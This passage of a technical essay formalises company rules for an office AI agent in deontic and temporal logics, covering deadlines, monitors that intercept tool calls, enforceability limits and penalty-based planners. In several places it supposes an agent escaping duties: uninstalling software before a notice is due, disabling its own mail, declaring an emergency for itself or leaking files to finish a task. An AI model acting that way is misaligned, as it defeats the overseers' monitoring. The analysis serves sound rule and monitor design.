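The first reading works better for R3, provided that the interval ends at the right time. Let actions carry times, so that install(editor, 10:00) is the installation of the editor at 10:00. Suppose the agent installs the editor, reads a price list at 10:20 and then has nothing to do:

- s₁ = do(install(editor, 10:00), S0)
- s₂ = do(read(prices, 10:20), s₁)

No action takes place at the 11:00 deadline, so the history doesn't grow and s₂ is still the current situation at noon and the next day. A fluent has only one truth value in s₂, so "the notice is late" cannot be false there at 10:30 and true at 11:30. If the agent makes another tool call at 14:00, a checker can compare the times and find the breach three hours late, but if the agent stays idle, the checker never finds it.

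One solution is to make the passing of time an event. Let tick(u) be the event of the clock reaching time u, and let Due(p, t, s) mean that a notice about p is due by t:

- Due(p, t, do(a, s)) ↔ ∃u (a = install(p, u) ∧ t = u + 60) ∨ (Due(p, t, s) ∧ ¬∃u a = notify(p, u))
- Late(p, do(a, s)) ↔ ∃t ∃u (a = tick(u) ∧ t ≤ u ∧ Due(p, t, s)) ∨ Late(p, s)

No notice is due or late in S0. The breach now has an event to mark it:

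1. The installation at 10:00 makes Due(editor, 11:00, s₁) true.
2. Reading is not notifying, so Due(editor, 11:00, s₂) is also true.
3. The clock reaches 11:00. Let s₃ = do(tick(11:00), s₂).
4. By the axiom for Late, Late(editor, s₃) is true.

The agent cannot postpone the deadline by reinstalling the editor, since each installation adds a new deadline without removing the old one. The clock needs only one tick for each deadline. If it instead ticks every five minutes, a notice sent at 11:03 for a deadline of 11:01 will wrongly count as on time.

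The definition of a lawful history also has to change. It counts only the agent's own actions, and the tick at 11:00 is not one of them, so it would classify s₃ as lawful. Adding a condition on Late corrects this:

Lawful(do(a, s)) ↔ Lawful(s) ∧ (ByAgent(a) → Permitted(a, s)) ∧ ¬∃p Late(p, do(a, s))

A notice at 11:40 ends the duty but deliberately leaves Late true, because a rule that depends only on the final state can permit too much. Ron van der Meyden pointed out this fault in Meyer's original system. If opening a door is permitted after killing the president, the system permits the whole sequence of killing the president and opening the door. If a late notice made Late false, such a system could also permit installing software, waiting three hours and then notifying.

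The other solution is metric time, which means treating times as objects that exist whether or not anything happens at them. The event calculus already does this, so the breach needs no tick:

Breach(p, t + 60) ↔ Happens(install(p), t) ∧ ¬∃u (t ≤ u ≤ t + 60 ∧ Happens(notify(p), u))

If an installation takes place at 10:00 and no notice is on record up to 11:00, a breach occurs at 11:00. These records are enough for an audit, but a program that has to raise the alarm at 11:00 in practice also needs a clock event to trigger it.

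In *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, Mellema and Dignum (2022) build a clock into their logic by assuming that every step takes the same amount of time. They use separate operators for violations by action and by omission. A violation by action requires that the agent brought about the forbidden thing just beforehand. A violation by omission requires a moment when the deadline has arrived and the agent is in violation. The omission operator covers the time since the duty began, because the agent could have complied at any point in that period.

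They label each violation with the rule, the agent, the time the duty began and the time of the violation. This lets them represent an agent breaking the same rule repeatedly, which an earlier logic of deadlines could not do for duties such as paying rent. The fluent Late has a similar weakness. If the agent installs the editor twice in a week and misses both deadlines, Late(editor, s) is true but does not record the second breach. Adding an argument for the deadline to Late would solve this.

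### Who failed to act?

Under the first two readings, a missing notice counts against the agent even if it could not have sent one. The third reading excludes such cases, and STIT ("seeing to it that") logics are designed to express it. The formula [i]φ means that agent i sees to it that φ, that is, its choice guarantees φ whatever the other agents do. The formula ◇φ means that φ is still possible at the present moment.

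Let φ be "the officer has been notified". If a colleague tells the officer about the editor, φ is true but [agent]φ is false.

STIT logicians write refraining as [i]¬[i]φ, meaning that the agent sees to it that it does not see to it that φ. In the basic logic, whether a choice guarantees φ depends only on the choice itself, so any agent whose choice does not guarantee φ counts as refraining, even if no available choice would have guaranteed φ. An agent with a broken mail server therefore refrains from notifying. The third reading also requires that the agent was able to act, which gives ◇[i]φ ∧ ¬[i]φ.

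Many philosophers think that a similar condition applies to duties, because an agent ought to do only what it can do. In *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, a paper for the 2020 DEON conference on deontic logic, van Berkel and Lyon formalise ten versions of this principle without choosing between them. With Oᵢφ for "it ought to be the case for agent i that φ", four of them are:

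- Ability: Oᵢφ → ◇[i]φ. The agent can guarantee that the duty is met.
- Violability: Oᵢφ → ◇¬φ. The duty can go unmet.
- Refrainability: Oᵢφ → ◇[i]¬[i]φ. The agent can refrain from meeting the duty.
- Control: Oᵢφ → (◇[i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ). The agent can guarantee either outcome.

The ability condition excludes duties that the agent cannot meet, and the violability condition excludes duties that nobody can break. Suppose the installer automatically informs the officer about every new program. Then the officer cannot remain uninformed (¬φ), so by violability the agent has no duty to notify. Traditional deontic STIT logic requires only ability, so an agent can have a duty to bring about something inevitable. A company that measures compliance should be wary of such duties, because an agent will score 100 percent on a rule that it cannot break.

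Refrainability alone is not enough. Van Berkel and Lyon point out that an agent can easily violate a duty to create a lunar eclipse, since it cannot create one. Requiring control is too strong for R3. The agent cannot guarantee that the officer will not be notified, because a colleague might do it, so requiring control would mean the agent has no duty.

Ability causes a different problem. Van Berkel and Lyon define it relative to a moment. Suppose the mail server fails at 10:05 and stays down until noon:

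1. At 10:30 the agent cannot notify the officer: ¬◇[agent]φ.
2. By the ability principle, O_agent φ → ◇[agent]φ.
3. Hence ¬O_agent φ: at 10:30 the agent has no duty to notify.

The same reasoning would release an agent that had disabled its own e-mail account at 10:01. It is better to ask whether the agent could have sent the notice at any point in the interval. In the situation calculus, the predicate Poss can express this:

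Omitted(p, s, s′) ↔ NoNotice(p, s, s′) ∧ ∃s″ (s ⊑ s″ ∧ s″ ⊑ s′ ∧ Poss(notify(p), s″))

An agent that disables its own account at 10:01 has still omitted the notice, because it could have sent one at 10:00. But if the server is already down when the agent installs the software and stays down until the deadline an hour later, the agent has not omitted the notice, because it could not have sent one. To prevent that case too, the company can forbid installing software when the agent cannot send a notice, which is an ordinary prohibition on an action.

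### What blocking can and cannot secure

A company may want a program that makes the agent comply, not one that only reports breaches. The program can enforce prohibitions by intercepting each tool call and refusing the forbidden ones. This does not work when the agent fails to send a required notice, because refusing calls cannot produce the missing notice.

Computer scientists express this difference in terms of safety and liveness. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property that something good eventually happens. Méry and Merz treat prohibitions as safety properties and obligations as liveness properties. They offer two versions of an obligation:

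- Strict: whenever the duty arises, the required event eventually occurs.
- Weak: whenever the duty arises, either the event eventually occurs or the condition behind the duty ceases to hold.

The weak version suits their bank loan example, because a client who clears the debt with an extra payment no longer has to pay the monthly rate. It suits R3 less well, because if the condition is that the agent has unreported software on its machine, the agent could install a program, use it for 50 minutes, uninstall it and never have to tell the officer.

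Neither version includes a deadline. Without one, no finite log can show that the agent has broken the strict duty, because the notice may still come later. A deadline turns the duty into a safety property, because the agent has definitely broken it if the deadline passes without the notice. However, a monitor may still be unable to enforce it.

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, shows why this does not follow. He considers monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has to judge each run on its own, without knowing what will happen next. If it rejects the beginning of a run, it must therefore reject every continuation, and it must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Only safety properties meet these conditions. Telling the program which step was refused, so that it can try another, does not make any more rules enforceable.

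But Schneider also found safety properties that no such monitor can enforce. One is the rule that nobody has to wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can't enforce it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, make this precise by dividing events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and ones that it can only observe. Clock ticks belong to the second group. They also require that a monitor stop every run that breaks the rule ("soundness") and no run that complies with it ("transparency"). One of their examples is a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. Their argument also applies to R3, with a clock that ticks once a minute:

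1. A history with an installation, 59 ticks and no notice breaks no rule yet, because the agent can still send the notice. A transparent monitor must allow it.
2. The monitor cannot prevent the 60th tick.
3. If the agent stays idle, the 60th tick completes the breach. The monitor is therefore not sound.

A monitor that refused all installations would be sound, but it would also stop agents that would have notified the officer on time.

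A monitor can enforce a rule in this sense only if every breach is completed by an event that the monitor could have prevented. A breach of R2 is complete when the agent deletes the record, and the monitor can refuse the deletion. With clock ticks added, a tick marks the breach of R3, but no monitor can prevent a tick. Rules that involve time can still be enforceable. Basin and colleagues' other example forbids logging in for three time units after a failure, and a monitor can enforce it by counting ticks and refusing any login that comes too early.

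Basin and colleagues prove that, for rules a finite automaton can represent, a program can decide whether a rule is enforceable, using memory polynomial in the size of the description. No program can decide this in every case for rules described by context-free grammars, which can also express unlimited nesting.

### Turning an omission into something a monitor can block

A company can sometimes replace a duty to act with a prohibition that has nearly the same effect. Schneider notes that the rule about waiting becomes enforceable if the wait is measured in the program's steps instead of seconds. R3 could require a notice within ten tool calls of the installation. After nine calls without a notice, the monitor would block any call except the notice.

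This does not guarantee a notice, because the office agent could stop after the ninth call, leaving the software on the machine and the officer uninformed. Schneider describes a similar rule for a seller who, once a customer has paid, may do nothing except provide the service. That seller can also stop working and never provide the service. If the agent has to log in to the mail server before it can send the notice, the monitor must allow the login as well, or the agent cannot meet its duty.

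A stricter solution is to require the notice *before* the installation. A breach would then be an installation without an earlier notice, which a monitor can block. However, the officer would also receive notices about planned installations that may fail or never take place.

Some monitors can insert actions as well as refuse them. *Runtime enforcement* means controlling a program while it runs, and *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes a classification of monitors by whether they can stop a run, suppress actions, insert new ones, or both suppress and insert. A monitor that can insert actions could wait until 10:59 and send the notice itself. This works for a standard message such as "the agent has installed the editor", but not if the notice has to explain why the agent needed the software or if sending it requires a password the monitor does not have.

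Even when insertion works, R3 requires the notice to come from the agent, so the log should still record an omission.

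## What should the agent do once a rule is broken?

A monitor cannot prevent every breach, because it cannot force a notice under R3 and may fail to recognise a confidential file under R4. Companies therefore also write rules for what to do when another rule is being or has been broken, which logicians call contrary-to-duty rules. The second half of R4 is one of these, since it requires the agent to encrypt confidential data if it does send them outside the company. Laws contain such rules too, such as Article 20 of the EU AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to take corrective action if the system does not conform to the Act.

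Standard deontic logic has trouble with rules for what to do after a violation because it only divides worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Every world in which the agent leaks a file is unacceptable, whether or not the file is encrypted, so the logic cannot treat one leak as less bad than another.

### Forrester's gentle murder

In 1984 James Forrester published an example that Castañeda later called the deepest paradox of deontic logic. Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. Let m be "Smith murders Jones" and g "Smith murders Jones gently":

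1. O¬m: Smith must not murder Jones.
2. m → O g: if he murders Jones, he must do so gently.
3. m: he murders Jones.
4. Hence O g, from lines 2 and 3.
5. A gentle murder is a murder, so g implies m. By inheritance, O g → O m.
6. Hence O m: Smith must murder Jones.
7. Whatever is obligatory is permitted, so line 6 contradicts line 1.

If we replace "murders" with "exports" and "gently" with "encrypted", the same steps show that an agent that leaks a file had a duty to leak it.

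One could write line 2 as O(m → g), which makes the whole conditional obligatory. Line 4 then no longer follows in standard deontic logic, but the new premise adds nothing to line 1. If Smith commits no murder, "if he murders Jones, he does so gently" is true by default, so O(m → g) already follows from O¬m. O(m → ¬g) follows in the same way, so the logic requires any murder to be violent just as much as it requires it to be gentle. *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (Joaquin, 2023) presents a version of the argument that starts from O(m → g) and derives line 2 with an extra principle, O(p → q) → (p → O q).

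### A duty about the murder that happens

Forrester's puzzle is a variant of one that Arthur Prior raised in 1958. If someone ought to help Jones, who has been robbed, it seems to follow that Jones ought to have been robbed. The usual answer is that only the helping falls under "ought", while the robbery is background. According to *Session 2*, a set of course notes on the limits of standard deontic logic, Forrester was looking for a case that this answer does not solve. Murdering gently is a way of murdering, so it is harder to keep the murder out of the duty.

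Joaquin reports that Sinnott-Armstrong (1985), in *A Solution to Forrester's Paradox of Gentle Murder*, nevertheless applies a scope solution to this case. Davidson's extra place for events offers a way to do so:

∃x (Murder(Smith, Jones, x) ∧ O Gentle(x))

In words, there is an event x that is a murder of Jones by Smith, and x ought to be gentle. The duty to be gentle now applies to the murder that occurs, and "murder" is outside the scope of O. Many gentle events are not murders, so we cannot use inheritance to infer "Smith ought to murder Jones" from "x ought to be gentle". For the office agent, the corresponding claim is that there is an export x, and x ought to be encrypted.

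However, an event has to happen to be gentle. If "x is gentle" implies "x happens", then by inheritance x, the murder, ought to happen. A defender could reply that the same event might have been something harmless, such as a handshake, but it is hard to see what would make the handshake and the murder the same event. The alternative is to restrict inheritance. Lou Goble's *Murder Most Gentle: The Paradox Deepens* continued the discussion in 1991, and in 2023 Joaquin still found no consensus on a solution.

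Joaquin proposes that "ought" applies to imperatives, such as "Stop!", and not to descriptions of what someone does. The step from O g to O m then fails, because "a gentle murder is a murder" is a fact, and no rule leads from facts to duties. But he also accepts, following Castañeda, that "go and clean your room" entails "go". By the same reasoning, "murder Jones and be gentle about it" seems to entail "murder Jones", so the problem may return in the logic of imperatives.

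Even if the event-based answer works, Davidson's x is a dated event, so the answer can't guide an agent that is still choosing between an encrypted and an unencrypted export. That agent needs a rule about types of event.

### Chisholm's neighbour

Roderick Chisholm had found a related problem in 1963. You ought to help your neighbour. If you help, you should tell them you are coming, and if you don't help, you shouldn't tell them. In fact, you don't help. With h for "you help" and t for "you tell them", one natural translation is:

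1. O h
2. O(h → t)
3. ¬h → O¬t
4. ¬h
5. Hence O t, from lines 1 and 2.
6. Hence O¬t, from lines 3 and 4, which conflicts with line 5.

Rewriting the conditionals removes the contradiction but makes one of the premises redundant. If line 2 is written as h → O t, it follows from line 4, since a conditional with a false first part is true. If line 3 is written as O(¬h → ¬t), it follows from line 1. Yet the four English sentences are consistent, and none follows from the others.

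The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* sorts the proposed solutions by what they change, such as the deontic operator, the connective "if", the treatment of actions and agents, or that of time. Claßen and Delgrande change several of these. They apply duties to actions, replace the ordinary "if" with a conditional that allows exceptions, and rank outcomes by how far they fall short of the ideal.

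### Ranking the alternatives

A rule in their system has the form δ ⇒ γ, where δ and γ describe types of action. It means that if the agent is committed to doing δ, it ought to do γ. If δ is "any action", the rule is unconditional. Let "export" stand for sending a confidential file outside the company, and "encrypted" for doing so with the aspect {encrypted}. R4 then consists of two rules:

- R4a: any ⇒ −export
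- R4b: export ⇒ encrypted

The method sorts these rules in stages. Obeying "if δ, then γ" means either not doing δ or doing γ. A rule is *exceptional* at a stage if no action can satisfy its "if" part and obey all the rules left at that stage. Only exceptional rules move to the next stage.

1. Stage 0 contains both rules. Obeying R4a means −export, and obeying R4b means −export ⊔ encrypted. Obeying both comes to −export.
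2. R4a is not exceptional, because there are actions other than exports. R4b is exceptional, because nobody can export and not export.
3. Stage 1 contains only R4b, so obeying the rules means −export ⊔ encrypted. R4b is no longer exceptional, because the agent can export and still obey by encrypting.
4. Stage 2 contains no rules, so every action obeys them.

The rank of an action is the number of the earliest stage whose rules it obeys. Doing something other than exporting has rank 0, an encrypted export has rank 1, and an unencrypted export has rank 2. In the Smith example, a gentle murder likewise has rank 1 and any other murder has rank 2.

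The ranks then determine what is obligatory:

- obl(γ | δ): γ leads to all the best outcomes that δ can reach, and to no others.
- per(γ | δ): γ leads only to the best outcomes that δ can reach.

With R4 as the only rule, obl(−export | any) and obl(encrypted | export) both hold. They do not conflict, because the first concerns what is best overall and the second concerns what is best among exports. The second does not become an unconditional duty to export in encrypted form when the agent exports, so line 4 of Forrester's argument does not follow.

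Because the definition of obl is strict, not exporting is no longer obligatory by itself if the company adds R2. "Not exporting" includes unapproved deletions, which are not among the best outcomes, so the duty becomes neither to export nor to delete without approval. A checker that has to report which rule an action broke should therefore compare the action with the rules rather than the derived duties.

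### Turning ranks into fluents

Calculating stages during planning would require special software. Claßen and Delgrande avoid this by calculating the ranks in advance and writing the result into the action theory as two numeric fluents. The fluent bad gives the rank of an action, and ideal gives the total so far. Despite its name, ideal increases as the agent's conduct gets worse. For R4 the axioms are:

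- bad(a, s) = 0 if a is not an export, 1 if a is an encrypted export, and 2 if a is an unencrypted export.
- ideal(S0) = 0
- ideal(do(a, s)) = ideal(s) + bad(a, s)

Suppose the agent exports a file with encryption, reads a price list, and then exports another file without encryption. The total goes from 0 to 1, stays at 1, and then rises to 3. A planner can minimise this total without using deontic logic.

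The compilation requires ranks that are the same in every situation, which Claßen and Delgrande guarantee for rules that mention no fluents. R4 is a borderline case because treating "export" as a basic action hides a test of whether the file is confidential, which is a fluent. Their translation can include such tests, but the company would have to check for itself that the ranks are the same in every situation.

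### Where the ranks go wrong

Two encrypted exports score 2, the same as one unencrypted export, and this scoring can lead a planner to the worse choice. Suppose the agent's task requires it to send three confidential files to a supplier, and its encryption tool handles only one file per message. Three encrypted messages score 3, and one unencrypted message with all three files scores 2, so the planner sends the files unencrypted.

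The ranks only give an order, but adding them treats them as amounts of harm. R4 does not imply that an unencrypted export is exactly twice as bad as an encrypted one. A planner could instead compare plans by the number of rank 2 actions first and break ties by the number of rank 1 actions. It would then send the three encrypted messages. Claßen and Delgrande present the sum as one option among many.

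Another fault appears in an example of their own, with two rules about table manners. When eating, one ought not to eat with one's hands. When eating pizza, one ought to. The pizza rule is exceptional, so the ranks are:

- 0 for not eating, or for eating something other than pizza without using one's hands
- 1 for eating anything with one's hands, including pizza
- 2 for eating pizza without using one's hands

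Claßen and Delgrande list eating other food with one's hands under rank 2, but by their own definition its rank is 1, because it obeys the pizza rule, the only rule left at stage 1. Eating pizza with one's hands follows the etiquette perfectly but also has rank 1, so the ranking implies that in general one ought not to eat pizza. The same effect could cause real trouble in an office. If a company wants ordinary e-mails unencrypted but salary letters encrypted, every correctly encrypted salary letter has rank 1, and a planner will avoid sending them if it can.

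Claßen and Delgrande trace the fault to rational closure, the reasoning method from which they took the stages. It was designed for statements about what is normal, such as "birds fly, but penguins don't". There is nothing wrong with being an abnormal bird, but the deontic version counts abnormal actions as bad. As a result, it treats an exception to a rule like an attempt to limit the damage after a breach, and eating pizza with one's hands and murdering gently both have rank 1.

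A company can sometimes avoid this by choosing its rules carefully. If it meant R4 to *allow* encrypted exports, it should write R4b alone. Encrypted exports then have rank 0 and unencrypted ones rank 1. A rule-writer can repair the pizza rules similarly, by restricting the general rule to food other than pizza, but then has to list every exception in that rule. Avoiding such lists was a reason for using conditionals with exceptions.

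The framework also has only one agent, and the action terms don't name it. If a log includes a colleague's actions, the colleague's leak raises the office agent's total unless somebody adds a condition like ByAgent. Claßen and Delgrande ignore preconditions for simplicity, so if the encryption tool is broken, an encrypted export is still the best way to export in the theory, although the agent cannot perform it.

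### Duties before and after

Chisholm's example depends on order, because one tells the neighbour *before* helping. Claßen and Delgrande add two kinds of rule for this. If the agent is committed to δ, then δ ⇒ₐ γ requires γ immediately afterwards and δ ⇒ᵦ γ requires it immediately before. The story becomes:

- any ⇒ₐ help
- help ⇒ᵦ tell
- −help ⇒ᵦ −tell

Only the last rule is exceptional. Telling and then helping has rank 0, starting with anything other than telling has rank 1, and telling without then helping has rank 2. Leaving the neighbour waiting is therefore the worst outcome, which seems right. But rank 1 includes both turning up unannounced and not turning up at all. Once the agent fails to tell the neighbour, the ranking does not favour helping over not helping, because the duty to help dropped out at stage 1.

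As a further side effect, the compiled version's formula for bad adds 1 for every action whose predecessor was not a "tell". An agent that tells its neighbour, helps and then reads two documents scores 1 for telling, 0 for helping and 1 for each document. The rule "any ⇒ₐ help" requires help after every action, so helping once does not satisfy it.

For the office agent, a rule such as export ⇒ₐ notify could require a report immediately after a leak. If this is the only rule, the agent scores 1 if its next action is anything other than the report. Reporting cannot undo the leak, since totals never go down, but failing to report makes the score worse. Unfortunately, logging in to the mail server first would also count as failing to report.

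Claßen and Delgrande relax this restriction in a 2021 follow-up, *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions*. They add the operators "within k steps, eventually" and "during k steps, always", so a rule can refer to what the agent intends to do in the near future. Telling the neighbour now and helping within k steps has rank 0. The agent can therefore buy supplies between the two, or log in before it sends a notice.

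The new logic describes conduct as traces, each a single infinite sequence of actions and states, and adopts Meyer's negation for longer sequences. It also lets a rule-writer put a test for a precondition before the action, so "encrypted export" can become "test that the encryption tool works, then export encrypted". The horizon still counts actions instead of minutes, which Claßen and Delgrande call crude. They keep the sum of ranks, so three encrypted exports still score worse than one unencrypted export.

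The paper compares its method with an earlier one by Meyer, Dignum and Wieringa, which gives every rule its own violation symbol, V₁, V₂ and so on. These symbols record which rules the agent has broken, which a single total does not. But somebody has to decide by hand which combinations of violations are worse than others, and each new rule doubles the number of combinations, so ten rules produce 1,024.

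### Penalties in a policy language

Another approach lets the rule-writer choose the penalty for breaking each rule. The Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), which dates from 2008, describes what an agent may, must and must not do in a changing environment. Its rules can be strict, or can hold "normally" and give way to other rules. In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) add statements of the form penalty(r, p), meaning that breaking rule r carries a penalty of p points. They translate the rules into answer set programming so that a standard solver can look for the best plan.

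An agent incurs a penalty at each step at which it does something a rule does not permit, does something it has a duty not to do, or leaves out something it has a duty to do. One action can break several rules and incur several penalties. R4 could be written as follows, with "plain" for an unencrypted export:

- r4a(m, k): ¬permitted(export(m, k)) if confidential(m), with a penalty of 1
- r4b(m): ¬permitted(export(m, plain)) if confidential(m), with a penalty of 1

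An encrypted export breaks only r4a and incurs 1 penalty point, while an unencrypted export breaks both r4a and r4b and incurs 2. These penalties are the same as before, but the company can change them. If it raises the penalty for r4b to 20, an unencrypted export incurs 21 points. The agent would then need at least 22 files to send before putting them all in one unencrypted message incurred a lower total penalty than encrypting and sending each one separately. Unlike the single total in ideal, the output also lists the rules the agent broke and the steps at which it broke them.

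Tummala and Inclezan test the language on a self-driving car in a small town with 14 locations, under 11 policy rules. Driving 20 miles per hour or more over the speed limit, for example, carries a penalty of 3 points, and rolling over a stop sign carries 2. Driving along a road takes 5 time units at more than 55 miles per hour, 10 at 36 to 55, and 15 at lower speeds, and a stop takes 2. In non-emergency mode the planner minimises penalties first and time second, and in emergency mode it does the reverse.

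In one example, the car has to get from location 6 to location 10. Under the non-emergency plan, it follows the speed rules, stops for a school bus, and arrives after 67 units of time with 0 penalty points. Under the emergency plan, it enters a "Do not enter" road, speeds on all four stretches, and arrives after 30 units with 15 penalty points.

The emergency plan has the car drive at 45 miles per hour on two stretches where that speed already incurs the maximum penalty for speeding. By the stated figures, driving at 85 throughout would take 20 units and incur no more penalty points. Either the model restricts speeds in a way the example leaves out, or the plan is not the best one.

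The experiments compare this planner with an earlier one by Harders and Inclezan, whose "Risky" mode ignores the rules and looks for the shortest plan. The second test domain is a building with nine rooms, some of them locked, contaminated or on fire. The table shows average times for finding a plan, over both modes of each planner:

| Scenarios | Earlier planner | Penalties | Penalties, improved version |
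|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, 14 scenarios | 2.3–3.4 s | 0.2–0.4 s | – |
| Traffic 1–10 | 0.6–1.8 s | 3.6–5.5 s | 2.6–3.4 s |
| Traffic 11–13 | 0.6–1.2 s | 12.6–18.6 s | 4.5–6.0 s |

Planning with penalties was faster in the building but slower in traffic, where the planner must also choose a speed. It has six speeds to choose from in the first ten scenarios and eleven in the last three. The improved version considers a rule only when the action it mentions is physically possible. These times are acceptable for planning a journey, but an office agent with hundreds of possible tool calls would face a much larger search.

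The plans also differ. In the fifth traffic scenario, the earlier planner's Risky mode produces a two-step plan in which the agent drives on while pedestrians are crossing. The new planner makes the agent stop for them even in emergency mode, which takes three steps. This improvement comes from a hard constraint rather than the ordinary penalties. Tummala and Inclezan assign a high penalty, such as 50 points, for breaking rules that protect people, and the constraint rejects every plan that incurs it.

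### Does a penalty still express a prohibition?

The need for that constraint suggests that a penalty alone is weaker than a prohibition. In emergency mode, the planner uses ordinary penalties only to choose between equally fast plans. It will therefore choose a plan that saves a single unit of time however many penalty points it adds, and multiplying the penalties by a thousand would not change that. This makes it critical who can declare an emergency. Tummala and Inclezan leave this to the agent's controller, and a company should make sure that the agent cannot declare one itself.

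Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, state that even a strict "not permitted" rule in this system only penalises the forbidden action rather than excluding it. Their program schedules hospital nurses. Understaffing a shift adds a penalty of 5 points plus 1 for each missing nurse, and ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3. If a shift needs three nurses, scheduling only one adds 7 points, while ignoring three preferences adds 9. A scheduler that minimises the total penalty would therefore leave the shift two nurses short to satisfy three preferences, although the rules do not permit understaffing. A separate hard constraint prevents shifts with no nurses.

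However, a legal prohibition also remains a prohibition when people break it and pay the fine. AOPL keeps the statement that an action is not permitted separate from the statement of its penalty, so an auditor can still classify the action as a breach. An agent in non-emergency mode will also take any detour to avoid a single penalty point, so it does not accept penalties to save time.

The agent will not give up its task, however, because its planner considers only plans that reach the goal. If all of these plans include a leak, the planner chooses the least bad leak. An ordinary planner that minimises ideal does the same. Under Claßen and Delgrande's definitions, an encrypted export is not permitted given "any action", because better actions exist. But if completing the task requires an export, the encrypted export is permitted given "complete the task". Whether the agent may go ahead therefore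 depends on whether the company treats the rule or the task as fixed.

Replacing R4a with a hard constraint settles the question in favour of the rule, but R4b is then never used in planning, because the planner never considers an export. R4b would still help an auditor judge how serious a leak was. It would also matter if the agent could override the constraint, or if the constraint failed to detect that a file was confidential.

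A company that wants to keep the penalties can instead add "stop and ask a manager" as an acceptable way to end a task. If stopping has no penalty, the planner may stop whenever that is quicker than finishing the work. If stopping has a penalty of 1 point and every breach has a penalty of at least 2, an agent in non-emergency mode will finish the task when it can do so without breaking a rule, and otherwise stop and ask.

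## Can events describe conduct that goes on continuously?

R5's limit of 100 dollars a day applies to a server bill that keeps rising while the agent does nothing. In the languages described so far, facts change only when an event occurs, so the bill would stay the same between events. To express R5, a rule-writer has to represent *running* a server as well as launching one, and calculate the bill at times when no event occurs.

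### Acts, activities and states

Lokhorst distinguishes three kinds of action. An act, such as launching a server, occurs at a certain time. An activity, such as copying a database, goes on for a period and involves change. A state of activity, such as staying logged in, also lasts for a period, but nothing has to change during it.

His single sort of "events" includes all three, so Occ(t) can mean that t occurs, goes on or obtains. A deontic predicate can therefore forbid copying the database in the same way as launching a server. However, his axioms don't measure how long an activity goes on or how much it uses up, so Occ(t) is true whether the copying takes a minute or all night.

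Reiter describes the usual way to represent activities in *Time, Concurrency, and Processes*, a chapter of his 2001 book. An activity becomes a fluent, and two instantaneous actions switch it on and off. Let launch(v, t) and stop(v, t) be the launching and stopping of server v at time t:

Running(v, do(a, s)) ↔ ∃t a = launch(v, t) ∨ (Running(v, s) ∧ ¬∃t a = stop(v, t))

Activities can then overlap in any way, since each has its own fluent.

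This also shows that permission to start an activity differs from permission to continue it. Suppose the company lets a server run only while an engineer is on call. Forbidding launches when nobody is on call is not enough, because the engineer may go off duty while the server is running. The company also needs a duty to stop the server at that point:

MustStop(v, s) ↔ Running(v, s) ∧ ¬OnCall(s)

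The start-and-stop method works well here because going off duty is itself an event, but it works less well for what happens in the middle of an activity. In Reiter's example of walking from x to y, the walker's location remains x until the action endWalk(x, y) makes it y. A rule against entering the corridor between x and y would never apply to this walker.

### R5 between two events

Suppose the agent launches server A at 00:00 and server B at 02:00, and stops both at 05:00. Each costs 20 dollars an hour. Reiter writes time(a) for the time of action a, and start(s) for the time at which situation s begins, which is the time of its last action. Let rate(s) be the hourly cost of the running servers. It rises by 20 with each launch and falls by 20 with each stop. The total is then:

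cost(do(a, s)) = cost(s) + rate(s) · (time(a) − start(s))

| Situation | Last action | Total, in dollars | New rate, in dollars an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | launch A at 00:00 | 0 | 20 |
| s₂ | launch B at 02:00 | 40 | 40 |
| s₃ | stop A at 05:00 | 160 | 20 |
| s₄ | stop B at 05:00 | 160 | 0 |

At 02:00 the total is 60 dollars below the limit. The two servers together cost 60 dollars over an hour and a half, so the total reaches the 100-dollar limit at 03:30, when no event occurs.

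If a checker tests cost(s) > 100 in each situation, the test is false in s₁ and s₂ and true in s₃. The checker finds the breach at 05:00, 90 minutes late and after 60 dollars of overspending. It reports the breach just as the agent stops server A, which the agent should have done earlier. If the quantity could fall again, as memory use can, the checker might miss the breach altogether.

A clock event at the deadline solved this problem for R3. The installation sets that deadline, so a program can schedule the event immediately. But the time at which the agent breaks R5 depends on every later launch and stop.

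### Making the crossing an event

Reiter's solution is a "natural action", which must occur when the laws of the domain predict it, unless an earlier action prevents it. His example is a falling ball that bounces when its height reaches zero. For R5, let limit(t) be the event of the total reaching 100 dollars at time t:

- natural(limit(t))
- Poss(limit(t), s) ↔ cost(s) < 100 ∧ start(s) ≤ t ∧ cost(s) + rate(s) · (t − start(s)) = 100

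Poss normally means only that an action can occur, so a history may leave it out. Reiter therefore changes the definition of an executable history. He states it for sets of simultaneous actions, but with one action at a time it becomes:

Executable(do(a, s)) ↔ Executable(s) ∧ Poss(a, s) ∧ start(s) ≤ time(a) ∧ ∀b ((natural(b) ∧ Poss(b, s) ∧ b ≠ a) → time(a) < time(b))

The last part requires any other action to come before the predicted natural action. In the example:

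1. In s₂ the total is 40 and the rate is 40, so Poss(limit(t), s₂) is true only for t = 03:30.
2. The action stop(A, 05:00) does not come before 03:30.
3. Hence do(stop(A, 05:00), s₂) is not executable. The history must contain limit(03:30) before the stops.

If the agent had stopped server A at 03:00, that history would be executable. The total would then be 80 dollars and the rate 20, so the predicted crossing would move to 04:00.

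The condition cost(s) < 100 is easy to forget. Without it, the equation would still hold immediately after the event, so the event would have to recur endlessly at 03:30, and the history could never continue past that time.

At 03:30 the total is exactly 100 dollars, which R5 allows. It exceeds the limit at every later moment, so the breach has no first moment, and the event marks the agent's last chance to comply. Reiter allows several actions in sequence at the same time, so the agent can still stop both servers at 03:30. A monitor that can insert actions could also stop them, since R5 does not require the agent to do it. This makes R5 easier to enforce than R3.

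### Continuous change in the event calculus

In *Representing Continuous Change in The Event Calculus*, Shanahan (1990) derives similar events on a single timeline. In his main example, somebody turns on the tap of an empty kitchen sink at time 0. The water rises 2 units of length per unit of time, so it reaches the overflow, at level 7, at time 3.5.

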